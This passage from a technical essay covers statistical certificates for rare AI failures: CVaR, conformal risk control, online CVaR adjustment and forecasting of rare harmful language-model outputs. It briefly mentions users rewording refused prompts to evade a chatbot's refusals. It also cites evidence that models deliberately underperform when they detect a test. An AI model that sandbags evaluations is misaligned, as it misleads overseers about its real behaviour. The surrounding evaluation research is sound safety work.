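Replacing each loss with the expected loss for its input, then calculating the CVaR of these expected losses, tells such systems apart. The result is 0.02 for the chatbot that fails at random and 0.4 for the one with fixed bad prompts. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* that the CVaR of expected losses is never higher than the ordinary CVaR, and that the two are equal if the input determines the outcome. An ordinary CVaR certificate therefore also covers groups defined by their inputs, but a high ordinary CVaR doesn't prove that any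 such group has a high average loss.

Duchi and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how ordinary CVaR can mislead. They fit a straight line through the origin to data in which 85% of the points lie on the right and are very noisy, and 15% lie on the left and have no noise. Minimising the average error gives a line that fits the right side and largely ignores the left. Minimising ordinary CVaR doesn't help the left side either, because the largest errors are mostly from noisy points on the right. Only minimising the version based on expected losses gives a line that suits both sides.

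The ordinary version can still be useful, however, because apparent randomness can have a hidden cause. Duchi and colleagues mention models that predict whether someone will reoffend. If such a model uses only the type of crime, two people with the same input may have different risks because of their income or where they live. Their outcomes look random to the engineer, but the people for whom the model does badly may still form a real group. The ordinary CVaR covers that group if it is large enough, whereas averaging the losses within each type of crime would hide it.

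For a language model, the engineer can run each prompt several times. If she runs 1,000 prompts ten times each, each chatbot will fail about 200 times. The one with fixed bad prompts will fail all ten runs on about 20 prompts. The one that fails at random will fail at least once on about 183 prompts, but three or more times on only about one.

Ten runs per prompt are enough to tell these two chatbots apart but not to measure the CVaR of expected losses accurately. For the chatbot that fails at random, the 5% of prompts with the most failures would have an average observed failure rate of about 0.13, although every prompt has a true rate of 0.02, because ranking prompts by observed failures picks out those that happened to fail. Duchi and colleagues prove an error bound for this method that depends on the number of prompts or the number of runs per prompt, whichever is smaller, so adding prompts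 alone doesn't remove the problem.

*SHARP* (2026) compares language models by a tail average over prompts. It combines several kinds of social harm, including bias and ethical failings, into one score and calculates the 95% CVaR of that score over 901 prompts. The result is 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.73 for DeepSeek-Chat, 5.99 for Mistral-Large and 8.40 for Llama-3 405B. By the dual form, each figure is also the highest average harm over any group of about 45 of these prompts. The figures describe only the tested prompts, so they are not guarantees for future ones.

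The choice of score mattered a lot. When the score was the probability that an answer does any harm, most models had a 95% CVaR above 0.96. That measure barely distinguished between them, because almost every model's worst prompts nearly always led to some harm.

### Searching for bad groups among chosen attributes

Most inputs occur only once, so an engineer often can't measure the expected loss for each of them. Li and colleagues let her choose a set of attributes, such as age, location or prompt length, and then look for the worst group of a given size that these attributes can describe. With a single attribute, the search covers only simple groups. If the attributes include the whole input and the correct answer, and the model's output is fixed by its input, the search is as conservative as ordinary CVaR.

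The engineer first trains a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. On another part, she takes the share 1−β of cases with the highest predicted losses and averages those predictions. She then adds the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the same cases, which gives essentially the actual average loss of the group that the second model picked out. Finally, she swaps the parts of the data, repeats the procedure and averages the results.

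If the second model predicts losses poorly, it may pick the wrong group and miss a worse one. Li and colleagues bound the estimate's error, and the bound grows with the second model's prediction error and with 1/(1−β). The estimate is therefore least reliable for small groups, the ones an engineer worried about rare failures would most want to use it on.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared four models to decide which to use for classifying satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. All four were about 60% accurate on 11,483 validation images from 2013 or earlier. They searched these images for groups on which the models did badly, using attributes such as location, year and cloud cover, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The loss in the table is cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and grows as the model gives the right answer a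 lower probability.

| Model | Average loss, older images | Average loss, newer images | Accuracy, newer images | Accuracy, Africa, newer images | Loss, Africa, newer images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

Someone choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked DenseNet IRM, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lower estimated worst-group loss, by a margin that grew as the groups became smaller. On the newer images, CLIP WiSE-FT did better on every measure, and its lead was largest in Africa, where every model was least accurate.

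This is encouraging but limited evidence. It comes from one choice between four models, and there was already reason to expect CLIP to cope better with new data because its developers had trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. The result also doesn't follow from the dual form, because the newer images were not just the old ones in different proportions. The estimates also depend on the choice of attributes. When Li and colleagues added the correct label, the worst-group losses of all the models became much higher.

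Another experiment applied the method to 4,788 warfarin patients, with groups defined using all of the models' inputs. All four models did poorly on their worst 5% group, where the squared error was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well there as the three more flexible methods, which was reassuring for doctors who prefer a simple model.

### When the mix of inputs changes

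The weights in the dual form can also describe a change in how people use a system. Curi and colleagues observe that CVaR guards against shifts that make any part of the data more frequent by up to a fixed factor, which is 20 at β = 0.95. If no case becomes more than 20 times as frequent, the new mean loss is at most α.

Suppose questions about medicines make up 1% of a chatbot's conversations, and a pharmacy chain then adopts it, raising their share to 20%. If the mix of questions within each topic stays the same, a 95% CVaR certificate at 0.05 still limits the mean loss to 0.05. Under a mean certificate at 0.02, a twentyfold change could raise the mean loss to 0.4. If the chain used the chatbot only for questions about medicines, their frequency would rise a hundredfold, and the CVaR certificate would only limit the mean loss to 0.25.

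After such a change, the engineer has only a limit on the mean, which allows many more severe failures than the original certificate did. If the failing inputs become twenty times as frequent, the rate of complete failures could rise from the original limit of 0.25% to 5%, which a mean of 0.05 permits. To keep the 95% CVaR at or below 0.05 even when some inputs become twice as frequent, she has to certify a CVaR of at most 0.05 at β = 0.975. The change can multiply an input's probability by up to 2, and the 95% CVaR can reweight it by up to another 20, so the original certificate must cover a factor of 40.

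If the 2% of prompts on which one chatbot always fails become 20 times as frequent, its failure rate rises to 40%. The chatbot that fails at random would still fail 2% of the time with a different mix of prompts. An attacker who has found a bad prompt can send nothing else, which increases its frequency by far more than a factor of 20.

The dual form offers no protection against inputs that were absent from the original distribution, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. The certificate therefore does not cover new kinds of input that appear in use, which the next section discusses. Duchi and Namkoong compare this approach with Wasserstein balls, another way to describe a limited change in distribution, which can include distributions with entirely new inputs. However, calculating the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is computationally hard and practical only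 in restricted settings.

### Why group certificates can't simply be pooled

If every group has a mean loss of at most α, so does the whole population. The same is true of quantile guarantees, because if at most 5% of cases in each group exceed α, at most 5% of all cases do. But the whole population's CVaR can exceed α even when every group's CVaR is at most α.

Suppose β = 0.9, and a hospital has certified a tumour model separately for two groups of patients. In one group, the model has a loss of 0.2 on 5% of scans and 0 on the others. The worst 10% of that group's scans average 0.1. In the other group, the loss is 0.1 on every scan, so the CVaR is also 0.1. If each group provides half of the scans, 2.5% of all scans have a loss of 0.2 and 50% have a loss of 0.1. The CVaR of the whole is

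(2.5 × 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1)/10 = 0.125

The overall worst 10% contains 5% of the scans from the group with occasional errors and 15% of those from the group with constant errors. The certificate for the group with occasional errors limits the average to 0.1 only for subgroups that contain at least 10% of its scans, so it allows this 5% to average 0.2. (Subadditivity doesn't help, because it concerns losses that add up within a single use and not a mixture of different uses.)

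When each group's CVaR is at most α, the overall CVaR is at most 2α, or 1.5α with two groups of equal size. If the overall tail includes at least a share 1−β of a group, those cases have an average loss of at most α. If it includes a smaller share, they contribute no more loss than the group's own tail would. Adding these contributions over all groups gives the bound. An engineer who has only the separate certificates can halve the target for each group and still guarantee α overall.

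She can avoid halving the targets by using the same cut-off c in the minimisation formula for every group. Each certificate then bounds a mean, and means can be pooled. In the example, each group has a CVaR of 0.1, but at a different cut-off. With c = 0.1 for both, the formula gives 0.15 and 0.1, which average to the correct value of 0.125.

Snell and colleagues bounded CVaR separately for two groups of nursery-school applications, divided by the family's financial status. Their method bounds each group's whole loss distribution, so an engineer could mix the two bounds to bound the overall CVaR, allowing for the chance that either bound is wrong.

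Conversely, an overall CVaR certificate gives only a loose bound on the CVaR of a single group. If a group makes up a tenth of all cases, its worst 5% is 0.5% of the whole. With an overall 95% CVaR of 0.05, the group's 95% CVaR can therefore be as high as 0.5, even though its average loss can't exceed 0.05.

### When the worst cases are mislabelled

The group with the highest measured losses may consist largely of mislabelled examples. If a radiologist marked the wrong area on a scan, a model that outlined the tumour perfectly would have a loss of 1. If 1% of calibration labels had such errors, they could raise the mean loss by up to 0.01 and the 95% CVaR by up to 0.2. With a CVaR limit of 0.05, errors in more than 0.25% of the labels would make a perfect model fail.

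Zhai and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to minimise CVaR. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, training on the average loss gave higher and more stable accuracy than training on CVaR. When they removed the 1,000 training cases with the highest losses, in five rounds of 200, the CVaR models became accurate and stable. The removed cases weren't necessarily errors, because some may have been people whose behaviour is hard to predict. They got clearer evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which harmed ordinary training only slightly but made CVaR training much worse.

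Their remedy, DORO, ignores the share ε of cases with the highest losses and calculates CVaR on the rest. The largest gain was on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. The table shows accuracy overall and in the worst of 16 groups.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
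| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% |

DORO also beat plain CVaR on COMPAS and on a set of online comments, by smaller margins. But in all these experiments, Zhai and colleagues used the validation data's group labels to choose the best version of each model, and they report that choosing well without them is very hard. The right ε is also unknown in practice. On CelebA, 0.005 gave the best worst-group accuracy, and larger values eventually reduced it.

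Ignoring the highest losses is dangerous in a certificate about rare severe failures, because real catastrophes are among them. With ε = 0.005, pattern D gets a trimmed CVaR of zero because the trimming removes all its complete misses. At the same ε, complete failures can make up about 0.75% of cases under a certified trimmed 95% CVaR of 0.05, three times as many as without trimming.

Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on the worst group's true average loss, but it is too loose to settle the question. The bound is at least 3σ√(ε/(1−ε)) divided by the smallest group's share, where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. If the smallest group's share is 5%, ε = 0.005 and σ² = 0.02 (pattern B's mean squared loss), the bound is at least about 0.6.

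Averaging the loss by input gives some protection against label errors without discarding any cases. If the errors are equally common everywhere, an error rate of 1% raises the average loss of any group defined by its inputs by at most 0.01, so the errors can't form a bad group of their own, as they can under the ordinary CVaR. This protection fails if the errors are concentrated, for example because one hospital labels its scans carelessly.

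The engineer could also have experts recheck the cases with the highest losses. At β = 0.95, only 50 of 1,000 calibration cases are in the tail. She should set the rechecking rule in advance and use the corrected score as the loss, so that calibration cases and future cases follow the same definition of loss. Rechecking only high losses will still miss severe failures that were wrongly labeled as successes.

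## From a certificate to deployment: confidence, number of uses and changed conditions

The CVaR test certificate limits complete failures to 1 use in 400. A hospital that installs the tumour model gets one system, calibrated on one set of scans, and that system's failure rate may be higher or lower than 1 in 400.

### Marginal and high-confidence certificates

A marginal certificate limits only the failure rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn. If the hospital's system was calibrated on an unlucky set, its failure rate will be too high for as long as the hospital uses it.

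Suppose a failure is yes-or-no, and the engineer chooses the least cautious setting that allows k failures among n calibration cases. Across calibration sets, the system's true failure rate then follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and a mean of (k + 1)/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, if there are no ties, this result doesn't depend on the shape of the data, because conformal prediction uses only the order of the calibration scores. The table applies the result to two limits from earlier sections.

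| | 1,000 cases, limit 5% | 1,999 cases, limit 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration failures allowed by a marginal certificate | 49 | 4 |
| Share of calibration sets that lead to a rate above the limit | 48% | 44% |
| Rate that one system in twenty exceeds | 6.2% | 0.46% |
| Calibration failures allowed at 95% confidence | 38 | 1 |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. An unlucky calibration set matters more when failures are rare. At the 5% limit, one system in twenty exceeds the limit by about a quarter or more. At the 0.25% limit, one in twenty has a failure rate nearly double the limit, because the setting depends on only a few calibration failures.

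A high-confidence certificate covers the particular system the engineer deploys, except with probability δ. The last row of the table shows what this requires at δ = 0.05. The engineer can also start from a chosen confidence and use the Beta distribution to find how many calibration cases she needs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does this for predictions of which states a controlled system can reach.

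One product can contain both kinds of certificate. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, limits hallucinations with a single setting, which it calibrates using conformal risk control. This gives a marginal guarantee. It limits omissions with two settings, so it can't simply take the smallest λ that passes. It uses *Learn then Test* instead, which gives a high-confidence guarantee. Even if a doctor sees the same percentage for both, only the limit on omissions applies to the particular system she is using.

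### The floor set by δ

When a high-confidence certificate is false, it places no limit on the failure rate. Let r be the certified severe-failure rate. Before calibration, the engineer knows that with probability at least 1−δ the system will fail at a rate of at most r, and that otherwise it could fail every time. The chance of a severe failure on the next use is therefore at most

(1 − δ)r + δ

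With r = 0.0025 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 5.2%. Almost all of it comes from δ, so lowering r to one in a million would only reduce the bound to 5%. A marginal certificate at 0.25% limits the same chance to 0.25%, because its average already includes the unlucky calibration sets. But by Markov's inequality, it gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 5%, unless the engineer also knows the distribution of rates.

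*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses the same algebra to build a marginal guarantee from a high-confidence one. It requires (1−δ)(1−r) to be at least the desired probability of no failure, and suggests splitting the allowed failure probability about equally between δ and r. For an overall limit of 0.25%, each would be 0.125%. An engineer who tests one fixed setting would then need 5,345 cases without a failure. Even the split that requires the fewest cases needs about 3,700, compared with 399 for conformal risk control.

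The bound of 5.2% is the worst that r and δ allow, and someone who knows how the engineer obtained the certificate can often derive a tighter one. Suppose she tests one fixed setting on 1,197 cases and deploys it only if none of them fails, which certifies r = 0.0025 at 95% confidence. A system with a true failure rate p passes with probability (1−p)¹¹⁹⁷ and then fails on the next use with probability p. The probability that both happen is never more than about 0.03%, because a system that fails often is very unlikely to pass. The engineer can rely on this smaller figure if the test cases were drawn like future ones, but a buyer who sees only r and δ has to use 5.2%.

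### From failure rates to numbers of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. For the table, we assume that each test certificate is true and that the system has the highest severe-failure rate its certificate permits.

| Certificate | Highest rate | Expected severe failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one in 100 independent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
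| Mean at most 0.02 | 2% | 20,000 | 87% |
| 95% quantile at most 0.05 | 5% | 50,000 | 99% |
| 95% CVaR at most 0.05 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 22% |

These expected numbers hold whether or not the uses are independent, because expectations always add, but the chances in the last column require independence. Without it, the chance of at least one failure in N uses can range from r, if all the uses fail together or not at all, to N times r, if no two fail together. For the CVaR certificate and 100 uses, the range is 0.25% to 25%.

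Clustering therefore changes how failures are distributed but not their expected number. If a million uses fail independently at a rate of 0.25%, the total will almost certainly be within 200 of 2,500. Suppose instead that a pharmacy's AI assistant reads each prescription once and reuses the result for 1,000 repeat orders, so that one error affects all 1,000. The expected number of failed orders is still 2,500, but there is an 8% chance of none and an 11% chance of 5,000 or more. If a single software update determined the outcome of every use, there would be a 0.25% chance of a million failures. Timing can matter too, since a hospital that could cope with 2,500 failures spread over a year might not cope with them all in a week.

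All uses of one system also depend on the same calibration set, which by chance can make the system's failure rate higher or lower. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of failures therefore follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the distribution for independent failures. For a system calibrated on 1,000 cases at the 5% limit, the number of failures in a million uses has a standard deviation of about 6,900, compared with about 220 if the failure rate were known to be exactly 5%. More uses would give a more precise estimate of the system's true failure rate but wouldn't bring that rate closer to 5%.

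### The data floor

Conformal risk control can't certify a mean loss below B/(n+1), even if every calibration case has zero loss, because it corrects for the unknown next case. To limit a severe failure to 1 use in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, and a single failure among them raises the requirement to 19,999. A high-confidence certificate for the same rate needs 29,956 cases without a failure at δ = 0.05.

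With too little data, no setting passes and the method falls back to the most cautious one, which could mean that the tumour model marks every pixel. The ordinary conformal method fails in a similar way. Pasche and colleagues note that it returns an infinitely wide interval when the permitted error rate is below 1/(n+1). The guarantee holds because such an interval always contains the right answer, but the interval doesn't help anyone decide how high to build a flood wall.

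A test without failures is consistent with any failure rate from zero up to the test's upper limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated language models on templates of school maths problems. Where a model made no errors on a million problems, the upper limit was still 5.3 errors per million, which would allow 5,300 errors in a billion uses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, the exact method usually gives a lower limit of zero, so it can't show that a dangerous behaviour exists until someone observes it.

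The value of a clean test also depends on which failure rates the engineer wants to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should lower the odds of a given rate of harmful answers against half that rate. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts couldn't halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 against half that rate.

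Kaur recommends better tests for rare harms rather than more prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide when the harm rate is 0.1%. If the attack worked equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrative. Evaluators would have to measure the real rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and such models may not exist for the most serious harms.

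All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If an engineer rewords 100 prompts to make 10,000, she may learn little more from them than from the original 100, because a model that refuses one version of a prompt will often refuse the others.

### When inputs change or users adapt

Both kinds of certificate assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The proof of conformal risk control relies on the new case being equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases, which is no longer true if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat children. The dual form of CVaR covers a limited change in how often familiar inputs occur, but not unfamiliar ones.

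A larger calibration set from the old scanner doesn't help. With a million scans, the engineer could estimate the old scanner's failure rate very precisely and still not know the new scanner's. The confidence parameter δ doesn't cover this error either, because it is only the chance of an unlucky sample from the right source.

Deployment can change the inputs. Once a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, some users will reword it until they find a version that works, and share it. A prompt that made up one use in a million during calibration might then make up one in a thousand. The model may also change its behaviour. Kaur mentions evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. In that case, the calibration losses come from behaviour that differs from the model's behaviour in deployment, even if the prompts are identical.

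Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome it was meant to predict. If a bank charges people more because a model expects them to default, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses this feedback by calibrating repeatedly, which keeps the risk controlled at each round while the predictions improve. It tests the method on credit defaults. For rare severe failures, repeated calibration requires a lot of labelled data. To certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need at least 9,999 new labelled cases after every change.

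### Controlling CVaR during use

The 2026 method of Chen and colleagues drops the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. It adjusts the system after every use and limits the CVaR of the losses that actually occur. For the chatbot with a cut-off λ on the automatic toxicity score, a lower λ is more cautious. After use t, the operator learns the loss L_t and calculates

ℓ_t = c_t + (L_t − c_t)₊/(1 − β)

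This is the transformed loss from the CVaR formula, with a cut-off c_t that may change over time. She then updates the setting:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(ℓ_t − α)

The step size γ determines how much λ changes after each answer. With β = 0.95, α = 0.05, γ = 0.05 and c held at 0, a complete failure lowers λ by 0.9975, while a harmless answer raises it by 0.0025. It therefore takes 399 harmless answers to raise λ back to where it was before one complete failure. If λ falls below 0, the chatbot declines to answer and the loss is 0.

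The method works because λ can't drift far. The sum of all the differences ℓ_t − α equals the total fall in λ divided by γ, so if that fall is limited, the average of ℓ_t can't stay much above α. A second update chooses c_t. It looks for the cut-off that would have given the lowest total of transformed losses so far, with a pull towards the middle of the range that weakens over time. Together, the two updates guarantee that after T uses

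CVaR of the realised losses ≤ α + C/√T

The constant C depends on β, α, γ and the ranges of the loss and the setting, but not on how the losses arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing λ. Similar methods for a mean have an error of order 1/T. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate for CVaR to the difficulty of learning from rare events.

The constant can be large. With losses between 0 and 1, β = 0.95, γ = 0.05 and a starting λ of 1, the expressions in the proof imply that the error falls to 0.05 only after about 5.2 million uses. Until then, the guarantee allows a CVaR of more than twice the target of 0.05. In practice the method can do much better, because the proof covers the worst possible sequence of losses.

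In their toxicity experiment, Chen and colleagues used responses from the language model Llama 3.2-3B. They measured the loss by the worst response that passed the cut-off, as in their quantile control experiment. They set β = 0.85 and α = 0.1 and compared three conditions. In the first, the mix of responses was stable. In the second, the responses gradually became more toxic. The third added sudden jumps.

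The realised CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three conditions, with larger fluctuations when the mix changed. The method lowered λ as the responses became more toxic. Chen and colleagues compared the method with a fixed cut-off calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, which kept CVaR well below the target throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the online method avoids needless refusals, but it does not show that the method prevents harm the fixed cut-off would have allowed.

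A second experiment gives better evidence of protection, using a portfolio of American shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. A fixed portfolio's tail losses rose steeply during the 2008 financial crisis and after the start of the COVID pandemic, while the adjusted portfolio's rose only moderately and stayed close to the target.

A bound on the past sequence doesn't limit the risk of the next use. Suppose a million uses have a realised 95% CVaR of exactly 0.05. Up to 2,500 of them can have been complete failures, and the next use can be certain to fail completely if an attacker has just found a new prompt that passes the cut-off. The method would lower λ only after that failure. That may be soon enough if the failure is an insulting answer from a chatbot, but it is too late if one answer could help someone to cause a catastrophe.

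The operator also has to learn the loss soon after each use. Toxicity is visible at once, but a wrong diagnosis may take years to discover, and λ would keep rising in the meantime. The guarantee also requires an option with the lowest possible loss, such as declining to answer, but a medical assistant that stops answering in an emergency may do harm that the loss doesn't include.

### Forecasting failures that calibration never showed

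If a failure is too rare to appear in the calibration set, an engineer can still try to predict it from cases that came close. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, offers ways to do this. Pasche and colleagues apply it to the calibration scores, keeping only those above a high threshold u and approximating the tail by

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

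Here S is the score of a new case, σ sets the scale, and ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. Theory supports this shape for most distributions if the threshold is high enough. The engineer estimates σ and ξ and uses them to calculate the score that only one case in 100,000 should exceed, even if she has only 1,000 cases.

The answer depends heavily on ξ. If 5% of scores lie above the threshold, the one-in-100,000 score is 8.5σ above it when ξ is close to 0, and 22.5σ above it when ξ is 0.2. These values of ξ are hard to tell apart with a small sample. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate. When they applied this to flood forecasting, they got finite limits where the classical method gave infinite ones. But *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method reaches its stated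 coverage only as the sample grows, and only under certain assumptions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that a prompt would cause a failure if someone sent it again, instead of recording whether it caused one. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. If the points lie near a straight line, the forecast extends that line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

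Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in 10,000. On this scale, a straight line means that the magnitude of log p shrinks by the same fraction, here a third, each time prompts become ten times rarer. The line then gives the engineer a warning before she has seen any failures, predicting a failure probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

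Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

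A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit, but calibration without any observed failures would give no estimate. A more serious concern is that the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who adapt their prompts to the model, or forecast for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One likely cause is a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test. The straight line then describes only the common kinds, and a better forecasting method wouldn't help if the common prompts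 contain no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and fine-tune the model to reduce it. However, a model could also become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained without guarding against this, the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so their main method ignores any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

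In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and the small test sets usually contained none of the strongest attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training that only lowered the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training to perform well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

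The largest gains thus came from artificial tasks, and the largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. Training also requires risk scores for a simulated deployment much larger than the test set, so someone has to collect the rare kinds of prompt beforehand. The model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in over 8,000 longer answers per model and found no leaks after training.

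All these forecasts replace the distribution-free guarantee with the assumptions that the tail keeps its shape beyond the observed data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Checking that test and deployment inputs are similar overall isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have arbitrarily different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

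## Choosing a guarantee: the three compared on the same systems

The choice of summary can decide whether a system passes. The table applies the three test certificates, plus a fourth that requires a severe-failure rate of at most 0.05%, to the four loss patterns from the first section. In pattern A, the tumour model misses 2% of every tumour; in B, it misses the whole tumour on 2% of scans; in C, it misses a fifth of the tumour on 10% of scans; and in D, it misses the whole tumour on 0.1% of scans.

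| Pattern | Mean (limit 0.02) | 95% quantile (limit 0.05) | 95% CVaR (limit 0.05) | Severe-failure rate (limit 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, pass | 0.02, pass | 0.02, pass | 0, pass |
| B | 0.02, pass | 0, pass | 0.4, fail | 2%, fail |
| C | 0.02, pass | 0.2, fail | 0.2, fail | 0, pass |
| D | 0.001, pass | 0, pass | 0.02, pass | 0.1%, fail |

Only A passes all four certificates. D has the same CVaR as A but fails the fourth certificate. C passes it because missing a fifth of the tumour doesn't count as severe.

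Two pairs of certificates accept only A. Both include the severe-failure rate, one with the quantile and the other with CVaR. If severe means a loss of exactly 1, a model could satisfy the pair with the quantile while missing 99% of the tumour on 5% of scans. The pair with CVaR limits such near-complete misses to about 0.25% of scans.

The certificates also need very different amounts of data. The next table gives the smallest calibration set that can support each one, which is enough only if every calibration loss is zero. The last column assumes one setting fixed in advance.

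| Certificate | Marginal guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 0.02 | 49 | 149 |
| 95% quantile at most 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 95% CVaR at most 0.05 | 399 | 1,197 |
| Severe-failure rate at most 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

An engineer who wants two high-confidence certificates to hold together has to divide δ between them. At δ = 0.025 each, certifying the severe-failure rate takes 7,376 flawless cases instead of 5,990. The marginal figures come from the standard rule, which assumes the next case incurs the full loss B. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* shows how to improve on any valid rule of this kind, including the standard one, so some systems could run at a less cautious setting with the same guarantee.

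### One image classifier, certified three ways

Snell and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison on a real system, because their method bounds the mean, the quantile and CVaR from the same data. Their classifier scores how likely each of 80 kinds of object is to appear in a photograph, and lists every kind whose score reaches a cut-off. The loss is the average of two shares, the share of the kinds present that the classifier misses and the share of the absent kinds that it wrongly lists. A perfect list has a loss of 0, while an empty list and a list of all 80 kinds each have a loss of 0.5.

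In each of 1,000 trials, they split 2,000 photographs at random into 500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They computed bounds for 500 possible cut-offs at δ = 0.05 and chose the cut-off with the lowest bound on one target. The tail level was 0.9 for both the quantile and CVaR, so CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 10% of photographs, not the worst 5% as in the test certificates.

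| Cut-off chosen for | Bound on mean | Bound on 90% quantile | Bound on 90% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.088 | 0.203 | 0.472 |
| Quantile | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
| CVaR | 0.107 | 0.190 | 0.453 |

Each summary's bound is lowest when that summary is the target, but targeting CVaR lowers its bound only slightly. Targeting CVaR instead of the mean raises the mean bound by 22% and lowers the CVaR bound by 4%. That 4% is a drop of 0.019, about as large as the CVaR bound's standard deviation across trials.

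The trade-off was larger on other data. For Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, choosing for CVaR lowered the CVaR bound from 0.700 to 0.570 but raised the mean bound from 0.147 to 0.241. For small images that each belong to one of 100 classes, the CVaR bound fell only from 0.664 to 0.627, while the mean bound more than doubled, from 0.156 to 0.353. That increase could make the system much less useful, since a list with the right class and half of the 99 wrong ones has a loss of only 0.25.

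A CVaR bound of 0.453 includes both loss that the classifier really incurs and an allowance for the uncertainty of estimating from only 500 photographs, so the worst photographs may not be that bad. Snell and colleagues also compared several bounding methods for each summary and measured the losses on the test photographs. The table uses the tightest method for each summary and adds the highest share of photographs that could have a loss of 0.5 or more under that bound, calculated with the formulas from the earlier sections.

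| Summary | Tightest bound | Measured value | Share at 0.5 or more, from the bound | Share at 0.5 or more, from the measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 | 11% | 9.6% |
| 90% quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% CVaR | 0.419 | 0.207 | 8.4% | 4.1% |

The bound exceeds the measured value by about 15% for the mean, 26% for the quantile and 100% for CVaR. If the engineer could certify the measured values, the CVaR guarantee would allow fewer than half as many losses of 0.5 or more as the mean guarantee. With the bounds she can obtain, CVaR loses much of that advantage.

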